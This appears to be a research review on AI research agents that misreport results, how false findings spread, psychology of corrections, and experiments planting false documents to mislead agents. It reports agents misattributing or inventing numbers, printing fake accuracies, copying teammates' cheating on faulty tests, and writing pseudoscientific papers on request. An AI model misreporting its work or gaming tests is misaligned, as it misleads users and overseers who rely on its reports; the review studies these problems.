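Nobody seems to have published a test of how often current AI agents check whether a paper has been retracted before relying on it. An auditor could measure this by giving agents ordinary research tasks that never mention retraction, in fields where some relevant papers have been retracted, and then checking the agents' logs to see whether they looked up each paper's status before using it.

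## How often AI research agents report results they did not obtain, and where those results go

Research agents write papers as well as read them, and they often report results their experiments did not produce. In a large test published in October 2026, most agent-written papers failed an integrity check. The agents seem to have misreported real numbers more often than they invented them, though the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears. Researchers know much less about what happens to the false results afterwards.

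### An integrity check on 135 papers

For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. They collected 15 problems, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, that an agent could pursue entirely in code. Nine agents attempted each problem. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of requirements, then ran experiments with no time limit and submitted a paper with its own code and logs.

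An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times. Its integrity criteria included whether the paper's numbers matched the logs and whether the code did what the paper described. A paper had to meet all of them to pass, and 21 of the 135 did. Among the 114 that failed, the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and claims of work the agent had never completed in 68.

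The strict pass mark explains only a small part of the failure rate, because lowering it to 90% of the criteria would have let through only 31 papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judge's verdicts and counted 2,376 integrity criteria across all the papers, or about 18 each. The papers failed 469 of these, roughly a fifth, and a typical failing paper failed about four.

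The agents differed a great deal. The last column of the table shows the average share of a paper's numbers that Alfaqeeh's team could trace automatically to a suitable source. The column covers 99 of the papers and understates how many numbers were sound.

| Agent | Papers passing, of 15 | Papers with numbers contradicting the records | Numbers traced automatically |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 76% |
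| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 17% |

GPT-6 Astra came first in a contest that it also judged, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 of them, and GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best integrity scores, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the agents' lead. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every agent and most lenient towards those from its own company, Anthropic, but the extra leniency towards Anthropic's agents could be due to chance.

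The second judge passed seven of the 24 papers that the first had failed, and failed one of the six that the first had passed. If the same proportions held for all 135 papers, the second judge would pass about 50. Most would still fail, but the count of 21 passes depends heavily on which model does the judging.

Some of the failures look more like poor self-checking than deceit. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had accepted its own work too easily. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch program. It then based its completeness check on that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete and the agent did not detect the omission.

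### Invented numbers and misattributed ones

An agent can fabricate a result by reporting a number it never computed, or misattribute one by reporting a real number from its files as the result of an experiment, metric or run that did not produce it. The benchmark's verdicts do not distinguish fabrication from misattribution, so Alfaqeeh's team examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand.

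Of these 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The team traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 were misattributed, meaning that they appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and six did not appear at all. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers, the team estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. The weighted results also imply that between a quarter and a third of the numbers lacked proper support.

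One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but in the files that value belongs to the unconstrained baseline run that the method was supposed to be compared with. In other cases, agents reported a standard deviation as an average error, or one run's result as the average of three.

The 81% figure is less reliable than it looks. When the team altered numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% still matched something in the agent's files, so an invented number would usually match something too. If agents had invented all 53 of the unsupported numbers, we would expect about six to match nothing, which is how many the team found.

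The sources of the matching numbers are the better evidence for misattribution. Most of the numbers belonged to a closely related result, such as the baseline's score on the same measure, which would be an odd coincidence if they were invented. A few matched only an unrelated line, such as a timer reading, and some of those could be inventions. Even the six missing numbers do not prove fabrication, since an agent may have computed a value without saving it or quoted it from an earlier paper. The judge found results typed directly into the code and presented as computed in only two of the 135 papers, which also suggests that crude faking was rare.

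A misattributed number misleads readers as badly as an invented one, but it is easier to correct because the right value is often in the logs. Outsiders need access to the logs to make that correction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

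### Checking where a number came from

An automatic search of an agent's files for each number in its paper catches numbers that appear nowhere in the files, but it accepts misattributed numbers because they do appear there. In the hand-labelled samples, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. One agent reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

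A useful check has to trace a reported number to the data, code and run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does this in three steps. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper, such as a table's row and column labels, with the words attached to each entry. Finally, it repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers to see how easily a wrong value would also have matched.

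The score in the second step is the number of words shared by the paper's label and the entry, divided by the square root of the number of distinct words in the two combined and by the square root of the number of distinct words in the label. If the label has nine distinct words, the entry has four, and they share three, then they contain ten distinct words together, and the score is 3 ÷ (√10 × √9), or 0.32. If they shared only one word, it would be 0.10. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten altered numbers.

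It certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those matched the human labels. But 80 of the 126 numbers it did not certify had a proper source, so anyone who treated an uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than not.

A language model given the same job had the opposite weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the sound numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods worked best together. Of the 129 numbers that the team had not used for tuning, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were sound.

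The judge scored Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as high on integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program could trace only 14% of the numbers in the Claude papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge checked a few headline figures, which were mostly right, and missed problems in the rest. They have not labelled enough of Claude's numbers to confirm this.

The problem may be easier to prevent while an agent is writing. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps a registry of every value its experiments produce, sorted by experimental condition. The writing agent can read the registry but cannot change it. If a number in the abstract or results has no match under the right condition, the system rejects the draft.

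Liu's team tested the system on ten topics with and without this check. Five papers met the quality threshold without the check, compared with three with it, but three of those five contained values that did not appear in any record. The test was small, but it shows how a process that selects papers by apparent quality can favour invented results.

A finding can be unsound even when its provenance is perfect. In another of Liu's runs, an agent compared eight ways of testing a statistical model, and all eight produced identical zeros. The paper passed the check because the zeros were real measurements, but they gave no basis for comparing the methods. An agent can also run an experiment many times and report only the best result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, an October 2026 study in which agents did this and mentioned it only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed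 improvement remained once the selection was removed.

### Earlier evidence and a more reassuring case

MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of machine-learning research that both Lee's and Alfaqeeh's teams cite, had already found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the tasks given to coding agents. That figure and the 84% of papers that failed in *Into the Unknown* measure different things. In MLR-Bench, an invalidated result may come from a broken experiment that the agent reported accurately. An agent could fail the newer test in *Into the Unknown* by reporting ten repetitions when it had run nine.

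*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 each for using the model. A main agent delegated parts of the work to subagents and had instructions to double-check what they reported. The researchers read the logs and found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had caught all five, and none reached the final draft.

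Five detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 50%, and the researchers could count only the misreports they noticed. But the agents in the two main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. The instruction to double-check may explain the difference from that benchmark. The standards also differed, since Kirgis's team looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments, whereas *Into the Unknown* checked each paper against about 18 criteria.

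The original researchers rejected both final papers, mainly because the experiments were poorly chosen and the evidence did not support the conclusions.

### An archive written and read by agents

A false result in a benchmark does little harm if it stays there, but it can do more if other agents build on it. An archive of agent-written papers makes that possible. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built one, AgentRxiv, and showed that agents benefit from reading each other's work.

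A group of agents was asked to write 40 papers, one after another, on how to make a small language model better at mathematics. The agents could devise new ways of prompting the model, and they measured its accuracy on 500 problems. Before writing each paper, they read five papers from ordinary scientific archives and five by earlier agents. Each paper took about an hour and a half and cost around $3.

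With access to the archive, the agents eventually found a method that raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. Without access, the best accuracy levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8%. Picking the best of 40 attempts on the same 500 problems will exaggerate the gain somewhat. But three further runs with the archive averaged 77.4%, and the best method also improved the same model's scores on three other tests, so much of the benefit was probably real.

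Some of the papers reported results that did not match the experiment. When code failed, a repair step sometimes deleted the central part of the method to remove the error. It could also write code that printed realistic accuracies based on random numbers. In other cases the agents ran out of attempts before the experiment worked, and the paper contained made-up results. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that their selection process contributed, because an automated reviewer may have given higher scores to drafts with higher accuracies.

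Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy themselves, so the agents did not invent the 78.2% figure in *AgentRxiv*. But the check did not protect other agents, which could retrieve a paper as soon as it was submitted. The search system ranked papers only by how closely their text matched the query. The main text describes no step for removing or labelling papers that failed the human check, so these probably stayed available to later agents, although Schmidgall and Moor do not say so directly.

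They also do not report whether any later agent built on a false paper. The task offered some protection because each new paper included its own test on the same 500 problems, and a method that had never worked would usually score badly. This would not help if the later agent also made up its results, and it would help less in fields where a test takes months or where an agent accepts an earlier finding without testing it.

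*An AI scientist benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes agents that had to discover the rules of a simulated world by experiment. When they could see logs from earlier attempts, some tried to read those instead of running new experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another. The old logs were not false, but an agent that relies on earlier records in this way would also inherit any errors in them.

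People can use AI research agents to produce false papers on purpose. *PseudoBench* (2026) asked seven research systems to write papers supporting 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as the invention of a perpetual motion machine. The systems almost never refused, and averaged between 3.5 and 14 minutes per paper. The paper's introduction warns that other research agents could retrieve such papers and build on them, but gives no example of this happening.

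An archive like Schmidgall and Moor's would make it fairly simple to test directly whether a false result changes what later agents try. Researchers could list the papers that failed the human check, use the search records to see which later agents retrieved them, and compare those agents' papers with others from the same run.

### Fabricated references in the medical literature

References to papers that do not exist are one kind of false material that researchers have measured on a large scale in the ordinary scientific literature. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of such references in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The audit covered 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, according to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reproduces part of its text.

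Reports measure fabricated references in two easily confused ways, by their number per 10,000 papers and by the share of papers with at least one. 林 (2026) reports in the introduction to an interview with Topaz, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Together, the early 2026 figures imply an average of about 1.6 fabricated references per affected paper.

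The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, puts the number of affected papers at nearly 3,000, or about 0.12% of those examined. A few had many more fabricated references than average. Topaz described a 2025 paper on a surgical topic in which 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated.

The true number of fabricated references could well be higher. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the team checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. Fabricated references may be especially likely to lack an identifier. Practical Neurology reports that the team estimated how often its system was right when it flagged a reference, but not how many fabricated references it missed.

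The audit also could not determine the cause. Practical Neurology lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI tools as possibilities. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely used chatbots would have been coming out, which suggests AI was a cause. Topaz told 林 that paper mills and changes in how journals review and index papers may also have contributed. When Topaz himself used a chatbot to polish a commentary, it added a false reference. He missed it despite checking, but a journal editor noticed it.

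Like a passing citation of a retracted paper, an invented reference in an introduction may not affect the paper's own results. An invented reference matters more in a review. Reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers, partly because reviews have longer reference lists. Topaz's team did not trace any effect on patients.

When the team checked, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Many were only months old, so it would be unfair to blame the journals for all of these. But an editor can often expose an invented reference by searching for its title, which is much easier than showing that a number came from the wrong run.

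Topaz fears that later papers will cite the affected ones and that developers will train new AI models on them, multiplying the false references faster than anyone can remove them. The audit did not test this. He recommends that journals check references automatically before peer review. This should stop many invented references, but it would not detect an experiment that an agent never ran.

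## Experiments that give false findings to human readers and to AI agents

Experiments can show what people or AI systems would have concluded without a false finding, because the researchers decide who sees it. Citation counts and audits show where the finding ended up, but they rarely show this. Psychologists have tested people this way since at least the 1980s, and researchers ran similar tests on AI agents in 2026. People who learn that a claim was false usually give up only some of their belief in it. The agents often adopted false conclusions that researchers had planted, but none of the agent experiments tested whether a retraction notice would have prevented this.

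### Readers who learn of a retraction

Greitemeyer (2014), in *Article retracted, but the message lives on*, tested whether students still believed a finding after hearing that its data were fabricated. He used a real case, in which social psychologist Lawrence Sanna had reported that being physically higher up makes people more helpful. In one of Sanna's studies, people going up an escalator supposedly donated more money than people going down.

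*The Undead Findings are Among Us* (Zwaan, 2014) describes an experiment in which Greitemeyer told two groups of psychology students about Sanna's findings and told a third, the control group, nothing. All the students rated the link between height and helpfulness, then wrote down every idea they had about it. One of the two informed groups then learned that Sanna's article had been retracted for fabricated data and that there was no scientific evidence for the link. Finally, all the students rated the link again.

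Students who read the article and never heard about its retraction believed in the link most. Those who heard about the retraction believed in it less, but still more than the control group, which had never seen the article. The control group is the right comparison because a reader who completely discounted the invented data would believe in the link only as much as someone who had never seen the article.

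The result is statistically fragile. According to the discussion below Zwaan's post, there were 155 students. The final ratings averaged +0.34 among those who knew of the retraction and −0.29 in the control group (P = 0.045). One commenter calculated a Bayes factor of about 1, meaning the data were about equally likely whether or not the groups really differed. Another suspected that neither average differed significantly from zero. If so, the students who knew of the retraction may not have believed in the link, but only doubted it less than the control group did.

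It may even be reasonable to keep a little belief in a finding after learning that it was fabricated. The second commenter recalled that Diederik Stapel said he made up data only for results he and his field already expected. If fraudsters choose plausible claims, a fraudster's choice of a claim is weak evidence that it is true.

### Why belief outlasts a correction

Greitemeyer's result would deserve little weight by itself, but it fits a much larger body of research on the continued influence effect, in which misinformation keeps influencing people's reasoning after a correction (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022, *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction*). In a typical experiment, described by Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, participants read a news report about a waterworks that shut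 down after many fish died. They first read that a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water, and later that there was no evidence against the company. Many still agree afterwards that the company should take responsibility.

Psychologists have two main explanations, and both could be true. One is that the original claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. The other is that readers build a mental picture of the event in which the false claim explains why the fish died. Removing the claim would leave a gap, so readers revise the picture only partly.

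Hey's team tested the second explanation on 435 people. They varied whether the accusation and the retraction came from credible journalists or from less credible bloggers, and whether participants learned this before or after reading each statement. Credibility affected people's final judgements only when they knew about it before reading, and largely through how they understood the event just after reading. This supports the second explanation, because participants who learned about the sources after reading still knew before they made their judgements. The result is also discouraging for retractions, since someone who read a fraudulent paper years ago learns only afterwards that its author was untrustworthy.

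Readers also think of their own reasons a claim might be true. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, these reasons stay in memory and support the belief even after a retraction removes its original basis. In Greitemeyer's experiment, students who gave more explanations for the link tended to believe in it more after hearing of the retraction. Other studies have found that writing explanations down makes a belief more persistent, so his procedure may have strengthened the effect. In a study by Davies, cited in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* (Greitemeyer and Sagioglou, 2015), people who neither produced nor received an explanation gave up the belief.

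Scientists who build on a finding are like the students who wrote explanations, because they have to work out why an effect might occur before designing the next experiment. But Zwaan points out that researchers may take a retraction more seriously than students do.

Retractions may also be harder to reason about than other evidence. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025), in *Retractions: Updating from Complex Information*, tested this with a task that involved no story. A box held a "truth ball", which was either blue or yellow, and "noise balls", half of them blue and half yellow. Participants had to judge the truth ball's colour. They saw the colours of several balls drawn at random, each put back after its draw, but did not know which draws were noise. They then either saw another draw or learned whether an earlier one had been noise. Learning that a draw had been noise served as a retraction.

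Suppose the box holds one truth ball and four noise balls. If the truth ball is blue, three of the five balls are blue, and if it is yellow, two are. One blue draw raises the chance that the truth ball is blue from 50% to 60%. A yellow draw would then bring the chance back to 50%, and so would a retraction, which tells participants that the blue ball was noise. Yet participants changed their beliefs about half as much, on average, after a retraction as after an equivalent new draw. They also took longer and were less accurate after retractions.

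Gonçalves and his co-authors favour the explanation that a new draw is evidence by itself, whereas a retraction has to be interpreted together with the draw it cancels. Participants handled a retraction better when it cancelled the most recent draw, perhaps because they could return to their previous belief. A scientist who learns of a retraction two years after reading the paper can't do that so easily.

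### How much belief remains

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this conclusion came from pooling two different measures.

Suppose a false claim raises people's belief from 40 to 80 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 60. The correction has removed 20 points of false belief and left 20. The meta-analysis counted the points removed as positive and the points left as negative, so the two would average to zero even though the correction had reversed half the increase.

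In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) separated the average reduction in false belief after corrections (0.48 standard deviations) from the false belief that remained (0.39). In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) used a different statistical model and estimated the reduction at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They also saw signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study corrections may not publish failed corrections, and those who study persistence may not publish cases where little false belief persisted.

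Simmons warns readers not to cite any of these averages because the studies differ too much. That seems right, but both sides agree that corrections have some effect and that some false belief remains.

Corrections occasionally work completely. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou told 114 people that Sanna's university had demanded the retraction of one of his articles, then told 68 of them that he had been cleared. On a scale from −5 to +5, those 68 then rated him +1.85 on average, compared with +1.63 among people who had never heard the accusation. But participants were judging a person, and they may have formed fewer explanations to support their opinion than Greitemeyer's students did for a scientific claim.

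The wording of a correction also affects how well it works. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compares four kinds of correction. Those that gave another explanation for the event lowered the average score for references to the false claim by about 2.5 points, and a direct denial without another explanation lowered it by 1.9. A vague correction without another explanation made no difference. Retraction notices that give no reason resemble this last kind. Chan, Jones and Albarracín (2017), in *Countering False Beliefs*, therefore recommend detailed notices that distinguish fraud from honest error.

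Belief in a contradicted finding also depends on whether the original journal and authors accept the correction. In an experiment from *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, participants rated their belief in a finding that later evidence contradicted. Belief averaged 78.9 when the contrary evidence appeared in a different journal and the original authors did not acknowledge it. It fell to 50.3 when the original journal published the evidence, and to 16.4 when the original authors also acknowledged it. The same people rated every version, which may have exaggerated the differences. Still, readers may retain more belief in a paper when an author disputes its retraction, as Lesné did.

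### One false document among true records

AI agents have not spent years attached to a finding, but they can be very easy to mislead. *DRNoise* (2026) uses 100 questions that an agent can answer only by combining several records. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer, but no document states it.

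The researchers tested each agent on every question with these records alone, then again after adding one ordinary-looking document that directly gave a wrong answer, with all the true records still in place. For the supplier question, that document was a short review in a trade publication that named a different company. The table gives averages over three runs for the four models that did well without the false document. The last column covers only the questions that each model had answered correctly without it.

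| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. Judging from GPT-5.4's search logs, one reason may be that the agent tends to stop looking once it finds the ready answer in the false document, whereas without that document it must combine several records to get an answer. With the false document present, the agent found both that document and at least one true record for every question, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of questions for which it found a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%.

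Stopping early is only part of the explanation. Without the false document, GPT-5.4 answered about 81% of the questions correctly but found a complete set of records for only 45%, so it often didn't need every record to answer correctly. In two of the three failures that the researchers examined in detail, the agent gave the planted answer even after it had retrieved records that contradicted it.

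The researchers then changed one feature of the test at a time. In their baseline run with GPT-5.4, the agent answered 12 questions correctly when the false document was present.

| Change to the test, with the false document present | Correct answers, of 100 |
|---|---:|
| No change | 12 |
| False claim presented as an official audit report | 12 |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| False claim presented as an anonymous forum post | 35 |
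| Two versions of an instruction to check summaries against records | 64 and 67 |
| A document that states the true answer directly | 63 |
| All the records supplied at once, without searching | 91 |

The last row shows that GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it was given all the evidence. The two specific instructions worked well, but they warned the agent about the kind of document the researchers had planted. With the general instruction, which is closer to what an ordinary user might write, the agent answered 72 of the 100 questions wrong.

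### False conclusions in research reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that write long reports instead of short answers. They took 100 research tasks, chose a false conclusion for each, and used their MisKnow-Agent system to generate documents supporting it. The documents looked like papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and named institutions of high, medium or low authority as their source. The researchers placed these documents among the sources the agents could retrieve. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion rather than just mentioning it.

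The main tests used two research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different language models. No report adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more documents made little difference. The average peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five.

| What the researchers varied | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
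|---|---|
| When the document appeared | 40.5% before research began, 44.2% during it, 85.5% just before writing |
| Authority of the source | 61.0% high, 57.7% medium, 46.2% low |
| Style of the document | 61.0% paper, 53.0% blog, 44.0% news article, 37.5% post |
| Position in the search results | 66.2% near the top, 65.5% spread out, 64.5% near the bottom |

Timing had the largest effect. When an agent encounters a false document early, later searches can turn up better evidence that replaces it. An agent that finds one just before writing does no further searches, so checking sources at that stage could be especially valuable.

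Position in the search results hardly mattered, but the researchers varied it only among results that the agent received. A false document that no search returned would do no harm. The effect of style is more worrying, since a fraudulent study usually looks like a paper from a respectable institution.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. They could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local sources and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. It was much more sensitive to the authority of sources than the other systems were. With three documents, it adopted the conclusion in 54% of reports when the sources were high-authority but only 8% when they were low-authority.

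The team tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence supported it. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without a defence, the three models adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports. The instruction reduced this range to 37–57%, and the checking agent reduced it to 20–58%.

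With both defences, the range was 15% to 62%. The combination worked best for two of the three models, but did worse than either defence alone for Intern-S1-Pro. The checking agent searched the same sources, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

The models could recognise these documents as misleading. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search examine each document, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of the five models later ran the research systems. This shows that a model can reject a document when asked to check it and still rely on it when writing a report. Because the documents were selected for unanimous verdicts, those verdicts do not measure how well the models detect falsehoods in general.

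### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

An agent can also copy another agent's conduct without being misled about any fact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and correct code would always fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specially to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Most of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

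When agents worked in teams, each could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. A label showed whether an automatic check had accepted the code. Among agents that saw cheating code labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Reversing the acceptance reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

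Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating much more than the audit note did if they came before the cheat was accepted, but apparently not if they came afterwards. When a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it did. In a further experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

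In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat, though its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 4%. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model and cites a different study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Vaid's result may not hold for every model or setting.

These were programming tasks, so they show that cheating can spread, but not that false findings can. The copied method did pass the faulty test, whereas an agent that relies on a fabricated paper has been misled about the facts. The closest parallel in research would be an agent that learns from earlier papers to report experiments it never ran. Agents could learn this in an archive like AgentRxiv, where they read one another's papers, but Vaid did not test this.

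One result suggests that the habit of cheating might not spread much through written work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for an empty record. An agent that reads a paper is more like the fresh agent, although a published paper may show the method more fully than notes do.

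### How far the results apply to real literatures

In *DRNoise* and MisKnow-Agent, the researchers wrote false documents to be persuasive and planted them where the agents could find them. The adoption rates therefore don't estimate how often agents accept findings from fraudulent papers in ordinary use. An agent searching the published literature will come across false papers less often, and many of those will be less relevant to its question.

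Few of the false documents had a visible rebuttal. In *DRNoise*, an agent could see that the planted answer was wrong only by combining records. In Zhu's study, authoritative sources directly contradicted some of the false conclusions, but others concerned methods, events or results that did not exist, so an agent might find no article denying them. A web search on a notorious fraud, however, may bring up news reports and critical papers. When the *DRNoise* team added one document that stated the truth plainly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63, so open disagreement in a literature probably gives agents considerable protection.

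In other respects, a real fraud could mislead an agent more easily than a planted document, which other publications have not repeated. Reviews and guidelines repeated Sato's results, so an agent checking them might have found several sources that seemed independent but relied on the same invented data. An obscure fraud may also attract no published criticism, leaving an agent in much the same position as in these experiments.

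None of the planted documents carried a retraction label, so the agents were like the students in Greitemeyer's experiment who read about Sanna's study and never heard of the retraction. Both agent studies therefore measure how readily agents accept a false claim, not how much of it they keep after a correction. Vaid's audit note is the closest thing to a retraction in the three studies, but it withdrew approval of a method, not evidence for a claim.

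A label might work very well, as it did for the larger models in the test on corrections to EU law. But an agent writing a report has to notice the label unprompted and then work out what it should conclude without the paper. Zhu's results show that an agent that can judge a document correctly may still fail to do this.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave agents real retracted papers with and without a retraction label. Researchers could run an agent without a retracted paper among its sources, with the paper unlabeled, and with the paper clearly labeled as retracted. Comparing the first two sets of runs would show how much the paper changes the agent's conclusion, and the third would show how much of that change the label prevents.

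Researchers could take the questions from the meta-analyses in the VITALITY study, because its recalculations already show which conclusions should change. They should also include some conclusions that stay the same, since otherwise the test would reward an agent for dropping every conclusion linked to a flagged paper.

A model's training data may cover a famous retraction, which would make the paper less likely to mislead the model even without a flag. To address this, the researchers could include papers that journals retracted after the model's training cutoff. They would also need to vary where the flag appears, since an agent may respond to the word "retracted" in a title but miss a separate notice that it has to look up.

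A small experiment would be enough. If 55% of reports relied on the retracted result when it was not flagged and 35% did when it was, about 100 questions in each condition would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *DRNoise* and Zhu's study each used that many.

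## Formal models of how false findings spread and are corrected

Researchers use mathematical models to study what happens when thousands of readers or AI agents build on each other's work for years, because an experiment on one reader or agent cannot show this. Several of these models depend on numbers that nobody has measured, so they cannot predict how much damage a fraud will do, but they can show which numbers matter most.

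### Why a retraction lags behind the claim

LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (2021), simulated a false finding that spreads between people like an infection. Each person has heard nothing, believes the finding, or knows about the retraction. At each step, the simulation picks two people who are in contact. A believer passes the finding on to someone who has heard nothing, but gives it up after meeting someone who knows about the retraction. Nothing happens when someone who knows about the retraction meets someone who has heard nothing, because people rarely mention the retraction of a paper the other person hasn't heard of.

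That last rule makes the retraction lag. Suppose 100 people can all meet one another, and one starts with the false belief and another with the retraction. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 98 would spread the claim and only one would spread the retraction. The retraction can reach few people until the claim has spread. In the simulations, an average of 40% of people believed the finding at some point in groups of 10, and 90% did in groups of 1,000.

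LaCroix and colleagues proved that a retraction eventually reaches every believer if people never stop sharing what they have learned and everyone in the network is at least indirectly connected. The result changes if people pass on news only while it is fresh. In a group of 100, if news stays fresh for 200 steps of the model, each person has about four conversations in which to share it, and some believers never hear about the retraction. If news stays fresh for 75 or 100 steps, the claim spreads but the retraction doesn't, and at 25 steps neither spreads.

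When the window is limited, a later retraction can leave fewer people believing the finding at the end, because more people are ready to hear the retraction. This is a poor reason for a journal to wait, because delay also tends to increase the number of people who ever believe the finding, and the model does not include the studies they run or the patients they treat in the meantime.

In the model, a retraction worked better when it started with the person who had started the claim, because it could follow the same path through the network, and worse when it started in a separate community with few links to the original one. In an experiment, people also gave up a contradicted finding most readily when the original journal and authors accepted the correction, but this was probably because they trusted the source, a factor the model does not include.

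### How well the model fits real researchers

In the model, false beliefs persist even without bias or stubbornness, because some people never hear about the retraction. This fits the RetractoBot trial, in which most authors who answered had not known about the retractions.

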